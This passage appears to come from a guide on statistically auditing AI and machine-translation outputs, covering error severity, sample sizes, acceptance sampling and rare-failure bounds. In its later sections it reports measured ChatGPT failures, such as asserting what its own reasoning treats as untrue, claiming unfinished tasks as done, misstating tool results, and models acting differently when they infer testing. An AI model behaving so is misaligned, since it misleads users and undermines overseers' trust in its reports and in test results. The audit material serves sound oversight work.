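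| Translation into | Share of sentences with a critical error | Agreement on whether there is one | Agreement on its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 28% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 31% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 50% | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Agreement on whether a sentence has a critical error is high for this kind of work. Training probably helped. For Italian, agreement was 0.91 between a translator who had attended the training and one who had asked for clarification. Their agreement with a colleague who had only the written guidelines was 0.70 and 0.65. The pattern did not hold for Chinese, where two of the translators may have worked together.

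But half of the sentences had been chosen because they contained slang, insults or other features that machines translated badly, so critical errors were common and often obvious. In an audit, critical errors may occur once in thousands of outputs, and reviewers who agree about obvious errors may not agree about rare, subtle ones. Some of the translators also marked mistakes in grammar or style as critical, although the guidelines reserved that label for errors with catastrophic consequences. Others missed critical errors because the translation read smoothly and they had not looked at the original.

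AI models don't always rank errors as people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to rate Chinese descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one planted error. When the students could see the picture, descriptions with the wrong gender averaged about 25 and those with the wrong clothing colour about 33. Those with the wrong age or type of clothing averaged about 53. GPT-4o also treated gender errors as the worst, but it rated colour errors slightly more leniently than age errors, as did two DeepSeek models. Only ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as the students, and its ratings varied less between error types.

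These models are old and a wrong shirt colour is harmless, so the experiment has little bearing on medical or legal errors. It is more useful as a warning about using human rankings as the standard. An earlier experiment with similar errors found colour errors to be the worst, ahead of gender errors. People's rankings can change with how the question is asked, and an AI model that matches one group's ranking may not match another's.

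The ORBIT results also showed that finding an error and grading its severity are partly separate skills, for both experts and AI models. An auditor should therefore test reviewers on severity separately, with examples on both sides of the line between major and critical.

Keeping the more severe of two grades, as the clinicians' team did, reduces the risk of underrating an error but causes more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly call 5% of harmless outputs critical, and their mistakes are independent, this rule wrongly flags nearly 10%. The auditor could report how many outputs both reviewers called critical and how many at least one did. A wide gap between the two numbers would mean the definition of "critical" needs work.

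### Whether severity grades predict consequences

Reviewers could agree perfectly on how severe an error is and still be wrong about its effect on readers. This is hard to test with people, but giving AI models translated exam questions offers a rough substitute, because wrong answers are a consequence anyone can count.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine-translated questions in up to 20 European languages. The errors included a French history question in which "600 C.E.–1450 C.E." became a period before the common era, and a Slovenian question in which two different answer options had the same translation. Four AI reviewers marked the errors, and the team compared these marks with the answers of eight other models. A model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly if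 the translation contained at least one marked error, after allowing for faults in the English version and whether the model had solved it. Among questions that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points.

Marked errors therefore seem to matter, although the study can't prove that they caused the drop. The average effect is small, so most of them probably did not change the answer. Severity grades are supposed to identify the ones that do. Reviewers graded each error as minor or major, but the analysis recorded only whether a translation had any error, so it provides no evidence that major errors do more damage than minor ones, let alone five times as much. The team has published its data, so someone could test this by estimating the two effects separately.

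Martos and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring real harm because it used instructions the hospital had given to patients. The AI it tested was a conventional translation system from Microsoft, not a large language model. In Somali, 92% of the sections it translated had an error likely to affect care, compared with 13% of those translated by professionals.

| Original | Translation | Grade |
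|---|---|---|
| Check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place before each feeding | Check that the "test tube" is in the right place | 1 (harms the patient) |
| Instructions to take asthma medicines when feeling unwell | Missing | 1 (harms the patient) |
| "Changes in sensation" after surgery | "Changes in poetry" | 2 (impairs care) |
| Call the doctor about "lethargy" | Call the doctor about "excessive sleeping" | 4 (unclear effect) |

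These grades are predictions, because translators judged what each error might do and nobody followed patients to see what happened. Pediatricians decided the cases the translators were unsure about. "Changes in poetry" may be less dangerous than its grade suggests, because a parent would notice the mistake and could ask about it, whereas nothing would alert a parent to the missing asthma instructions. Until someone compares severity grades with outcomes, an auditor should present the grades as expert opinion about risk, and perhaps ask reviewers to record separately whether the reader would notice the error.

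### Rates, fixed limits and expected harm

Three repairs could replace a single weighted score.

**Reporting a separate error rate for each severity level** keeps the most information and requires the fewest assumptions. It makes the difference between the clumsy and polished systems obvious. However, separate rates don't give an overall verdict, and each developer can advertise the rate that looks best.

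The auditor can turn the rates into a verdict by setting **limits that cannot be traded off**. For example, a system might pass only if critical errors occur in at most 1 output in 1,000 and major errors in at most 1 in 10. The clumsy system would pass, and the polished one would fail however well it writes. The auditor should set only a few limits, because each one adds another way for a good system to fail by bad luck. With ten independent limits that each wrongly fail a good system 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong failure is about 40%. Whether an error is classed as major or critical can also decide the verdict, which gives people a reason to dispute it. A second reviewer should therefore check borderline errors without knowing how close the system is to its limit.

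**An expected-harm estimate** puts a cost on each error:

expected harm per answer = sum over severity levels of (errors per answer × chance that an error causes harm × cost of that harm)

Suppose a critical error has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, a major error has a 20% chance of causing a $100 loss, and minor errors cost nothing. The clumsy system then causes an expected loss of $2.60 per answer and the polished one $100.80. These inputs are guesses, but the auditor can test how much the verdict depends on them. The polished system has the lower expected loss only if the average critical error costs less than about $40, and hardly anyone would claim that dangerous advice costs so little. If the break-even cost were $4,000, the auditor should report that the verdict depends on a number nobody knows.

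The formula can also account for different readers if the auditor calculates it for each group and weights the results by group size. But expected harm is still a weighted sum, with dollars in place of penalty points, so enough small savings can outweigh a death, just as enough clean text outweighs a critical error in the MQM score.

For most audits, fixed limits are the best basis for the verdict. Expected harm can help the auditor choose the limits, and the separate rates belong in the published results so that readers can apply stricter limits of their own.

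### Why weights still suit routine work

Translation companies' use of weights is often reasonable where one critical error already fails the text, because the weights then mostly trade minor errors against major ones. A client may well prefer a manual with one confusing sentence to one with twenty spelling mistakes, and a weighted score can reflect that preference in a way that separate limits on minor and major errors can't.

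A single translation also contains too few errors for separate rates to mean much. If a reviewer finds two major errors in 1,000 words, the next 1,000 could easily contain none or five. The weighted score is uncertain too, but it gives the project manager one number to compare with the client's allowance and track across jobs. The company can adjust the weights until the verdicts match those of experienced reviewers, and if a verdict looks wrong, someone can reread the text before publication.

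Weights are also fairly safe for comparing systems that make the same mix of errors. If 80% of every system's errors are minor, 19% are major and 1% are critical, the systems will rank in the same order whatever the multipliers. Thellmann and colleagues found something similar when they estimated how their eight models would have scored without translation errors. The scores rose by about 1 to 4.6 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. Wang's results suggest that AI models often make different mixes of errors, so an auditor should check the mix before relying on a weighted ranking.

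An AI audit can use weights in the same limited way. A company that wants to know whether its summaries have become clearer since the last update can give minor errors 1 point and major errors 5, and track the average score. Critical errors should stay out of that score and have their own limit.

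## How large a sample average quality requires

Once critical errors have their own limit, the weighted score measures routine quality. An AI system may write millions of answers, so an auditor has to estimate its average score from a sample and decide how many answers to read. Translation companies mostly choose their sample sizes by habit or by contract.

### Sampling rules in practice

Samples usually contain 500 to 5,000 words, but Lommel and colleagues mention reviews of up to 20,000. Some reviewers take passages from a long text, and others pick complete short texts until they reach the planned number of words. ISO 5060 is only guidance, so it leaves the choice to the company. Its final draft has just a one-page annex on sampling.

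Large public buyers have written rules on how much to check. According to Strandvik (2017), in *Evaluation of outsourced translations*, the European Commission's translators long revised a fixed 10% of each outsourced translation and gave the translation a mark of 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Almost 95% of translations got one of the top two marks, which should have meant they were ready to use. Yet Commission staff also checked two-thirds of the outsourced pages beyond the 10% sample.

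One reason was that language departments did not dare to rely on a spot check for draft laws. The marks were also unreliable, because some evaluators had too little time and gave the translator the benefit of the doubt, and others gave good marks to translations that were useful only as drafts.

The European Commission's *Tender specifications* (2017), for a contract covering five language pairs, required evaluators to draw a sample each month from all the pages a contractor had delivered and mark each page in it. At least 90% of the sampled pages had to get an 8 or a 10. If they didn't, the contractor lost 20% of the month's payment. A second failure within nine months raised the deduction to 40%. A third raised it to 60% and ended the contract.

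Under the European Parliament's *Instructions for Main Contractors* (2025), every assignment gets a mark based on a random sample of its text. The contractor loses half the payment for a mark below 60 out of 100 and all of it for a mark below 30, unless the Parliament asks for a corrected version and finds it acceptable.

These rules set a percentage, a pass rate or a payment, but none of them sets a required precision.

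### The sample-size formula

Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, start from the precision instead. They assume that each sentence either contains an error or doesn't, that the probability *p* is the same for every sentence, and that errors are independent. The share of faulty sentences in a random sample of *n* then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share, which gives the margin of error:

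margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Their example is a good translation with one error per page, or one in 15 sentences, so *p* is about 0.07. For a margin of ±0.02:

n = 3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 0.0004 = 625 sentences

At 17 words per sentence, that is a little over 10,000 words, or 42 pages. Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin to ±0.01 requires four times as much text, about 2,500 sentences or 42,000 words. A margin of ±0.02 is fairly wide, since a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 0.09 would fit the result.

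The formula counts all errors equally, but a pass or fail score weights them by severity. This makes the score less stable because a few heavily weighted errors contribute much of the total. The next table shows how many sentences an auditor needs to estimate three different averages to within 20%, assuming that errors of each severity occur independently.

| What the auditor averages | Errors per 1,000 sentences | Sentences needed |
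|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 60 minor, 10 major | 1,370 |
| Penalty points (1 and 5) | 60 minor, 10 major | 2,460 |
| Penalty points (1, 5 and 25) | 60 minor, 10 major, 1 critical | 4,930 |

A single critical error per 1,000 sentences doubles the amount of reading. This is another reason to keep critical errors out of the average.

Ordinary samples are far smaller than this. The translation about European electoral law had three minor and three major errors in 1,300 words, or about 14 points per 1,000 words. If a client treats it as a sample of the translator's work, the margin of error is roughly ±13 points. The translator's usual rate could therefore meet the strict legal buyer's limit of 5 points or nearly reach the lenient technical-help buyer's limit of 28.

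### Why a fixed percentage is the wrong rule

The formula does not include the size of the collection. The uncertainty comes from which sentences happen to land in the sample, and a larger sample reduces it whether the collection contains ten thousand sentences or ten million. Collection size matters only when the sample covers a substantial part of the collection, because then less remains unread. For that case, Gladkoff and colleagues multiply the margin by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where *N* is the number of sentences in the collection.

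With 0.07 errors per sentence, the results are as follows:

| Sentences in the collection | Sample needed for ±0.02 | As a share of the collection | Margin from a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 385 | 38% | ±0.047 |
| 10,000 | 588 | 5.9% | ±0.015 |
| 100,000 | 621 | 0.6% | ±0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 625 | 0.06% | ±0.0015 |

A 10% sample is too small for the first collection and wastefully large for the last two. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) reports 2,344,323 pages for 2024, of which contractors translated 30%, or about 700,000. Ten percent of those would be about 70,000 pages, but by the formula, fewer than 170 are enough to estimate the average to within ±0.01. The 10% rule is also unsuitable for marking individual translations, which is what the Commission used it for. Ten percent of a five-page translation is half a page, which gives a margin of error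 of about ±0.17.

Reading an entire collection removes sampling error only for that collection. Gladkoff and colleagues point out that a client who checks every word of a 1,000-word job still has only a 1,000-word sample of the supplier's work. Similarly, an AI auditor making a claim about future answers should leave out the finite population correction, even after reading most of last month's output.

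### The three ranges of sample size

Lommel and colleagues recommend different methods for three ranges of sample size. The last column gives the margin from the formula, again at 0.07 errors per sentence.

| Words in the sample | Recommended method | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 300 | Statistical quality control, which includes acceptance sampling | ±0.12 or wider |
| About 300 to 5,000 | Ordinary linear score | ±0.12 to ±0.03 |
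| Above about 5,000 | Non-linear score, with a stricter limit for long texts | Below ±0.03 |

The lower boundary is hard to justify. According to the paper, statistical uncertainty stops doing significant harm at around 300 words, but by the formula the true rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.19 at that length. Elsewhere it states that even 2,000 words leave significant uncertainty, and that a stable rating takes more than 200 sentences, or 3,400 words. A 300-word review makes sense if the whole text is 300 words long, because then there is no sampling error.

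The 200-sentence figure comes from Gladkoff and colleagues' simulation of a different measure, how heavily editors change a machine's draft. They judged the margin of error too wide to rely on below 200 sentences and recommended samples of more than 4,000 words. For error rates, the margin shrinks smoothly as the sample grows, with no threshold at 200 sentences, where it is ±0.035, half the rate itself.

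The upper boundary exists because readers are less tolerant of errors in long texts. It is unrelated to precision, which depends on how many outputs the auditor reads.

Lommel and colleagues also cite the American Translators Association's certification exam, in which candidates translate two one-page passages and two reviewers assess the work. The second reviewer reduces the effect of one reviewer's harshness, but only the second passage adds evidence about how the candidate translates other texts.

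### Errors that come in clusters

Gladkoff and colleagues call independent errors the best case, because a reviewer needs a much larger sample to catch errors that cluster. Lommel and colleagues agree that errors in a text are generally not independent. One error can trigger others, and different people may have translated different parts.

Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect:

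design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of sampled items in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation within clusters. If ρ is 0, finding one faulty item doesn't help the auditor predict whether others in its cluster are faulty. If ρ is 1, either all the items in a cluster are faulty or none are. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

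Suppose a company's AI system answers customers through thousands of prompt templates, each with its own instructions. About 10% of the answers contain a major error, and ρ is 0.2 because a badly written template causes errors in many answers.

| Sample | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 templates, 1 answer each | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 |
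| 200 templates, 5 answers each | 1.8 | 556 | ±2.5 |
| 50 templates, 20 answers each | 4.8 | 208 | ±4.1 |
| 50 templates, 100 answers each | 20.8 | 240 | ±3.8 |

The first three samples take equally long to read, but the first gives almost five times as much information as the third. The last takes five times as long to read as the third and gives only slightly more information. With 50 templates, a sample of any size gives at most as much information as 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 independent answers.

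An auditor doesn't need to know ρ in advance. If the sample has the same number of answers from each template, the auditor can calculate an error rate for each template and treat those rates as the data. The margin is then about 1.96 times their standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of templates sampled. If the company has only 50 templates and the sample covers all of them, differences between templates no longer add to the margin, because none were left out.

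Whole documents are clusters too. With 40 sentences per document and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.95, so the earlier example would require about 1,840 sentences instead of 625. Reviewers often need the whole document to judge a sentence, so the extra reading may be unavoidable.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

A translator delivers one translation, but an AI system can answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster, and the same formula applies. To estimate an average, sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts is better than sampling ten answers to each of 100.

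One answer per prompt can't show whether the system is consistent, though. Suppose two systems each get 3% of answers wrong. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If an auditor asks each question ten times, the first system gets 97% of the questions right all ten times, and the second only about 74%. Someone can repair the first system by finding the questions it fails on, but that won't help with the second.

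An auditor can measure consistency with little extra work by collecting a second answer for some prompts. If 10% of answers are faulty and the two answers are independent, the verdicts should differ for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of prompts. If they differ for only 9%, ρ is about 0.5, and about half of the variation comes from the prompts. The same reviewer should judge both answers, because two reviewers may judge the same answer differently.

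### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes an auditor only has to decide whether a batch is good enough. Acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, sets a sample size and a maximum number of defects in advance. Suppose the plan is to inspect 125 answers and accept the batch if at most 3 are defective. The probability of acceptance is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 or 3 defects:

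| Defective answers in the batch | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 5% | 12% |

If a 1% error rate is satisfactory and 5% is unacceptable, this plan rejects a satisfactory batch 4% of the time (the producer's risk) and accepts an unacceptable one 12% of the time (the consumer's risk). It may accept or reject batches with error rates in between. Accepting a batch also doesn't establish its error rate precisely. After finding 3 defects in 125 answers, the auditor can only put the rate between about 0.5% and 7%.

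Under the Commission's 2017 tender, evaluation follows ISO 2859, a standard for such plans, but the published rule gives a pass rate without a number of pages. The number matters a great deal to both sides, as these figures for independent pages show:

| Pages that are really good enough | Chance of a penalty, 20 pages checked | Chance of a penalty, 100 pages checked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 1% |
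| 85% | 60% | 90% |

Lommel and colleagues recommend these methods for very small samples, but the methods can only make the risks of a wrong decision explicit, because no method can get much information out of one page. If a reviewer checks 15 sentences and passes the translation when at most two have errors, a good translation with errors in 7% of its sentences fails 8% of the time, and a poor one with errors in 20% passes 40% of the time.

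For AI outputs, a batch could be one week's answers or everything a new model version writes in a trial. The auditor should not let a developer resubmit an unchanged system after a rejection, because under the 125-answer plan a system with 5% defective answers has a 48% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The plan also assumes that defects occur independently, so the 125 answers should come from as many different templates as possible.

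ISO distinguishes between inspecting isolated batches and inspecting a series. Each isolated batch has its own calculated plan, while a series uses switching rules that can make the checks stricter or looser. A system that a company checks every week fits the second approach, provided that the checks become strict again whenever the developer updates the model.

### More precision from the same reading

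Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and takes a random sample from each. The overall estimate weights each group's average by its share of all outputs. This removes the risk of drawing too many outputs from an easy group by chance.

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are routine, with errors in 2% of them, and 30% are about legal questions, with errors in 20%. The overall error rate is 7.4%. With 1,000 answers, a simple random sample has a margin of ±1.6 percentage points, and sampling each group in proportion to its size narrows the margin only to ±1.5. Taking 55% of the sample from the legal answers, where the results vary more, would narrow it to about ±1.35. But the auditor has to know roughly how much the results vary within each group, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise.

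An automated reviewer can also help correct the human average for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose it scores all 10,000 answers and the average is 90, but the 200 answers that people also read average only 88 on the same automated score. Those 200 answers are evidently slightly worse than the full set. If human scores rise by 0.5 points for each automated point, the auditor can raise the human average by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Statisticians call the automated score a control variate.

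Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested both methods on WMT data. They used samples of 5% to 50% of the segments to predict the average score that one professional had given a whole set of translations. The combined method used documents as strata and a prediction from automated scores as the control variate. On the test data, it reduced the average error as follows:

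| Languages | Error of a random sample | Error with both methods | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.203 | 0.188 | 7% |
| Chinese–English | 0.359 | 0.283 | 21% |
| English–Russian (different scale) | 1.601 | 1.482 | 7% |

In a large collection, reducing the error by 21% is equivalent to reading about 60% more text, and reducing it by 7% is equivalent to reading about 16% more. These are average gains, and a particular sample can still be worse than a simple random one. Saldías and colleagues also tried taking more segments from documents that seemed to vary more, judging by the automated scores. On their development data, this made the error about a quarter larger than with random sampling, because the scores poorly predicted how much the human marks varied.

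In theory, a control variate multiplies the margin by √(1 − r²), where *r* is its correlation with the human scores. The individual metrics in the development data had correlations of only 0.28 to 0.47. At 0.4 the margin shrinks by 8%, but at 0.8 it would shrink by 40%, as much as it would from reading almost three times as much. Newer automated reviewers find many more errors, so the gains may now be larger, but an auditor would have to measure the correlation on the outputs in question. The method isn't limited to translation. Saldías and colleagues cite Chaganty and colleagues (2018), who found broadly similar results for summaries and answers to questions.

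A poor automated reviewer does little harm here because the estimate is still based on the human scores. If the automated scores are unrelated to the human ones, the correction shrinks towards zero. Saldías and colleagues advise caution with 30 or fewer human-reviewed items, because a chance correlation between the two sets of scores could mislead.

### When another reviewer is worth more than a larger sample

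All of these margins treat the reviewer's marks as correct. Saldías and colleagues also tried to predict each professional reviewer's average from the marks two other professionals gave the same segments. The typical error was about 0.3 points for English–German and 0.8 for Chinese–English. A sample of less than 10% of the reviewer's own marks, at most about 100 segments, predicted the average better. With larger samples, the result depended more on who reviewed the text than on which segments were sampled.

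If reviewers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, an audit with one reviewer has a margin of about ±2 points, no matter how many answers that person reads. With nine reviewers, the part of the margin that comes from differences between reviewers falls to ±0.65 points. An audit of 900 reviews should therefore have nine people read 100 answers each rather than one person read all 900.

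## Why fixed sampling rates miss rare serious failures

A sample of 900 answers can measure a system's average quality fairly well, but about 91% of such samples will contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

Auditors who read a fixed percentage of outputs will miss most rare serious failures. The margin of error for an average depends on how many outputs they read and hardly at all on the percentage, but an auditor who reads 1% of the outputs will find only about 1% of the individual failures. If a chatbot gives a million answers a month and 100 of them are dangerous, a 1% check finds about one, and users receive the other 99. If a smaller company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month with the same failure rate, a 1% check finds a dangerous answer about once every eight years.

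### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

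p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three.

| Outputs read, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | Under 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 hours |

Checking the sample in the last row would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. If the sample contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the auditor would need about 474,000 outputs to support the same claim. To have a 95% chance of producing 300,000 clean outputs, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 6 million, which is much lower than the rate being claimed.

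The rule comes from medicine, where a drug trial is often too small to reveal a rare side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect drug companies to use it. The rule can make a harmless drug look risky. If none of 600 patients has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 200, even if the drug never causes it. The bound reflects how much evidence there is and is not an estimate of the danger.

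*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI outputs. The system translates plain English into a formal language for engineering designs, and a program checks the result and sends errors back for correction. All 604 test cases ended with no errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper rightly limits this claim to cases like those tested.

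The rule also assumes a simple random sample of outputs. If the outputs come from comparatively few prompt templates and a bad template makes all its answers fail, the auditor should use the number of templates as *n*. Finding no failures in 300,000 answers from 1,000 randomly chosen templates would then show only that fewer than about 3 templates in 1,000 are bad.

### When the margin of error shrinks to zero

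The usual formula for the margin of error, which Gladkoff and colleagues use for translations, breaks down when a reviewer finds nothing:

margin = 1.96 × √(0 × 1 ÷ n) = 0

If a reviewer checks 15 sentences and finds no errors, the standard formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. By the exact calculation, the true rate could be as high as 18%. The standard formula fails because it estimates uncertainty from the errors in the sample, and this sample has none.

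The usual formula for a 95% interval also works poorly when a sample contains only one failure. For one failure in 10,000 outputs, it gives a range from about −1 to 3 per 10,000, while an exact interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The usual formula therefore includes impossible negative rates and leaves out some plausible high ones.

Some researchers replace a zero with a small positive number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, use this formula:

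estimated rate = (failures + ½) ÷ (outputs + 1)

For no failures in 10,000 outputs, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. Because the estimate is never zero, an auditor can always compare two versions of a model by dividing one failure rate by the other. But it is only a sixth of the upper bound here, so an auditor who wants to show that a system is safe should report the bound.

### False alarms at low prevalence

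All these calculations assume that reviewers catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a study found none, and the same question applies to an AI audit. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, a clean sample has to be a quarter larger to support the same claim, or 375,000 outputs instead of 300,000.

False alarms cause more trouble. Suppose the prevalence of a serious failure (the share of all outputs that contain it) is 1 in 10,000. A reviewer catches 80% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs. For a million outputs, the results are:

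| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 1 flag in 126 is real. With *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are real = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If 10% of the outputs were failures, 90% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. A reviewer who looks reliable on a practice set full of errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms in real work.

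A second reviewer with the same error rates, checking only the flagged outputs, would leave 64 real failures and 100 false alarms flagged. A third would leave 51 real failures and 1 false alarm. Each round removes nearly all the false alarms but loses a fifth of the real failures. Repeated review would probably work less well in practice, because an output that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the next.

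Correcting the flagged share for known error rates works when failures are common, but not when they are as rare as they are here. The reviewer flagged 1.0079% of the outputs. With the right false-alarm rate of 1%, the correction gives the true prevalence of 1 in 10,000. If the auditor assumes a rate of 0.99%, the estimate more than doubles, and at 1.01% it is negative. Nobody can measure a false-alarm rate that precisely without checking a huge number of good outputs, so someone has to read the flagged outputs.

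### Failure rates in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues published some of the best figures on how often serious failures occur in real use. They had an AI grader check one response in each of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. The last two columns show the results of applying the earlier formulas to their rates.

| Failure | Per 100,000 responses | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one |
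|---|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 322.3 | 4% | 930 |
| Claims to have done a task that it did not do | 259.1 | 7% | 1,200 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 33% | 2,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 53% | 4,700 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 95% | 58,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 96% | 81,000 |

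A sample of 1,000 outputs is enough to find the common kinds of dishonesty, but it will almost certainly miss the two rarest failures, which could kill someone.

The figures for the rarest failures are the least certain. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 50,000 as unsafe help with self-harm, false alarms would make up 2 of the 3.7 cases per 100,000. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

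The team calculated that a completely new kind of failure would have to occur in about 3 in 100,000 responses for an audit of this size to find it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The resulting rate is seven times the bound that the rule of three gives for 700,000 clean responses. One example among 700,000 may not stand out as a new kind of failure, even if the grader would recognize it once someone had described it. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including an example.

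### Shared, shifting and deliberate failures

A translator's misreading of a number usually affects one document, but an AI model can repeat a mistake for everyone who asks a similar question. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on about 100,000 variations of each of several school mathematics problems. They asked each question many times and took the majority answer, which removes most random slips. The remaining failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about coffee, 86% of another model's failures occurred when the recipe used one cup of water, because the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons.

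A serious failure may be rare simply because few people ask the question that triggers it. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for an obscure drug, and 1 question in 100,000 is about that dose. If a shortage of the usual drug makes the question 100 times as common, the failure rate rises to nearly 1 in 1,000, although the model hasn't changed. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from last month's outputs doesn't account for such a change.

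Updates also change the failure rate. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which ChatGPT misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses, while the rate of needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. The rate of hateful content went from 11 to 38, then 18, then 39 over four successive versions. The typical failure rate varied more from week to week within a single version than it did between versions, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time.

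To predict such changes before a release, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the old model, have the new model write the next response, and count the failures. When a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and the worst prediction was 21 times too low. An auditor can use this method to decide what to look for in a new version, but still needs a fresh sample after the release.

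Some users deliberately look for failures, which a translator's clients seldom do. If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, somebody may find that prompt and share it. Auditors can learn little about how hard such a prompt is to find from a random sample of ordinary conversations.

Tests that try to provoke failures have the opposite limitation. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on these prompts correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in only 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance. The simulated conversations were right in 12. An auditor should therefore report the failure rate in ordinary use separately from how easily a determined user can cause a failure.

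Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer they are being tested and behave differently. Test results may therefore not match behaviour in real use.

### A two-stage review with numbers

An auditor can find many more failures with the same amount of reading by concentrating on the riskiest outputs. Suppose a chatbot has given a million answers, 100 of which contain a serious failure, and auditors have time to read 20,000 of them. A simple random sample would contain two failures on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none.

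In a two-stage review, an automated filter first checks all million answers. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it flags about 10,000. The auditor divides the rest by subject, separating medical, legal and financial answers from everything else. People then review a random sample from each group. A typical result might be:

| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Failures found | Each failure counts as | Estimated failures |
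|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Passed, high-risk subject | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Passed, other subject | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All answers | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 17 | | 90 |

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. Every flagged answer had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so each failure found among them counts as five. The weighted estimate is 90 failures in a million answers, close to the true number. Without the weights, the auditor would report 17 failures in 20,000, which is 8.5 times the true rate.

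People found 17 failures instead of about two, which gives the developer many more examples to study. But the review hardly helps to prove that failures are rare. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 9,000 answers from the last group means that the group could still contain up to 300 (3 ÷ 9,000 × 900,000). The total could therefore be nearly 400, or about 4 in 10,000. A simple random sample of 20,000 with two failures would give a slightly lower upper bound of about 3 in 10,000.

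The estimate is weakest for the large group of answers that the filter passed. Finding one failure there would add 100 to the estimate and more than double it. To show that the group contains fewer than 10 failures, people would have to read about 270,000 of its answers and find no failures.

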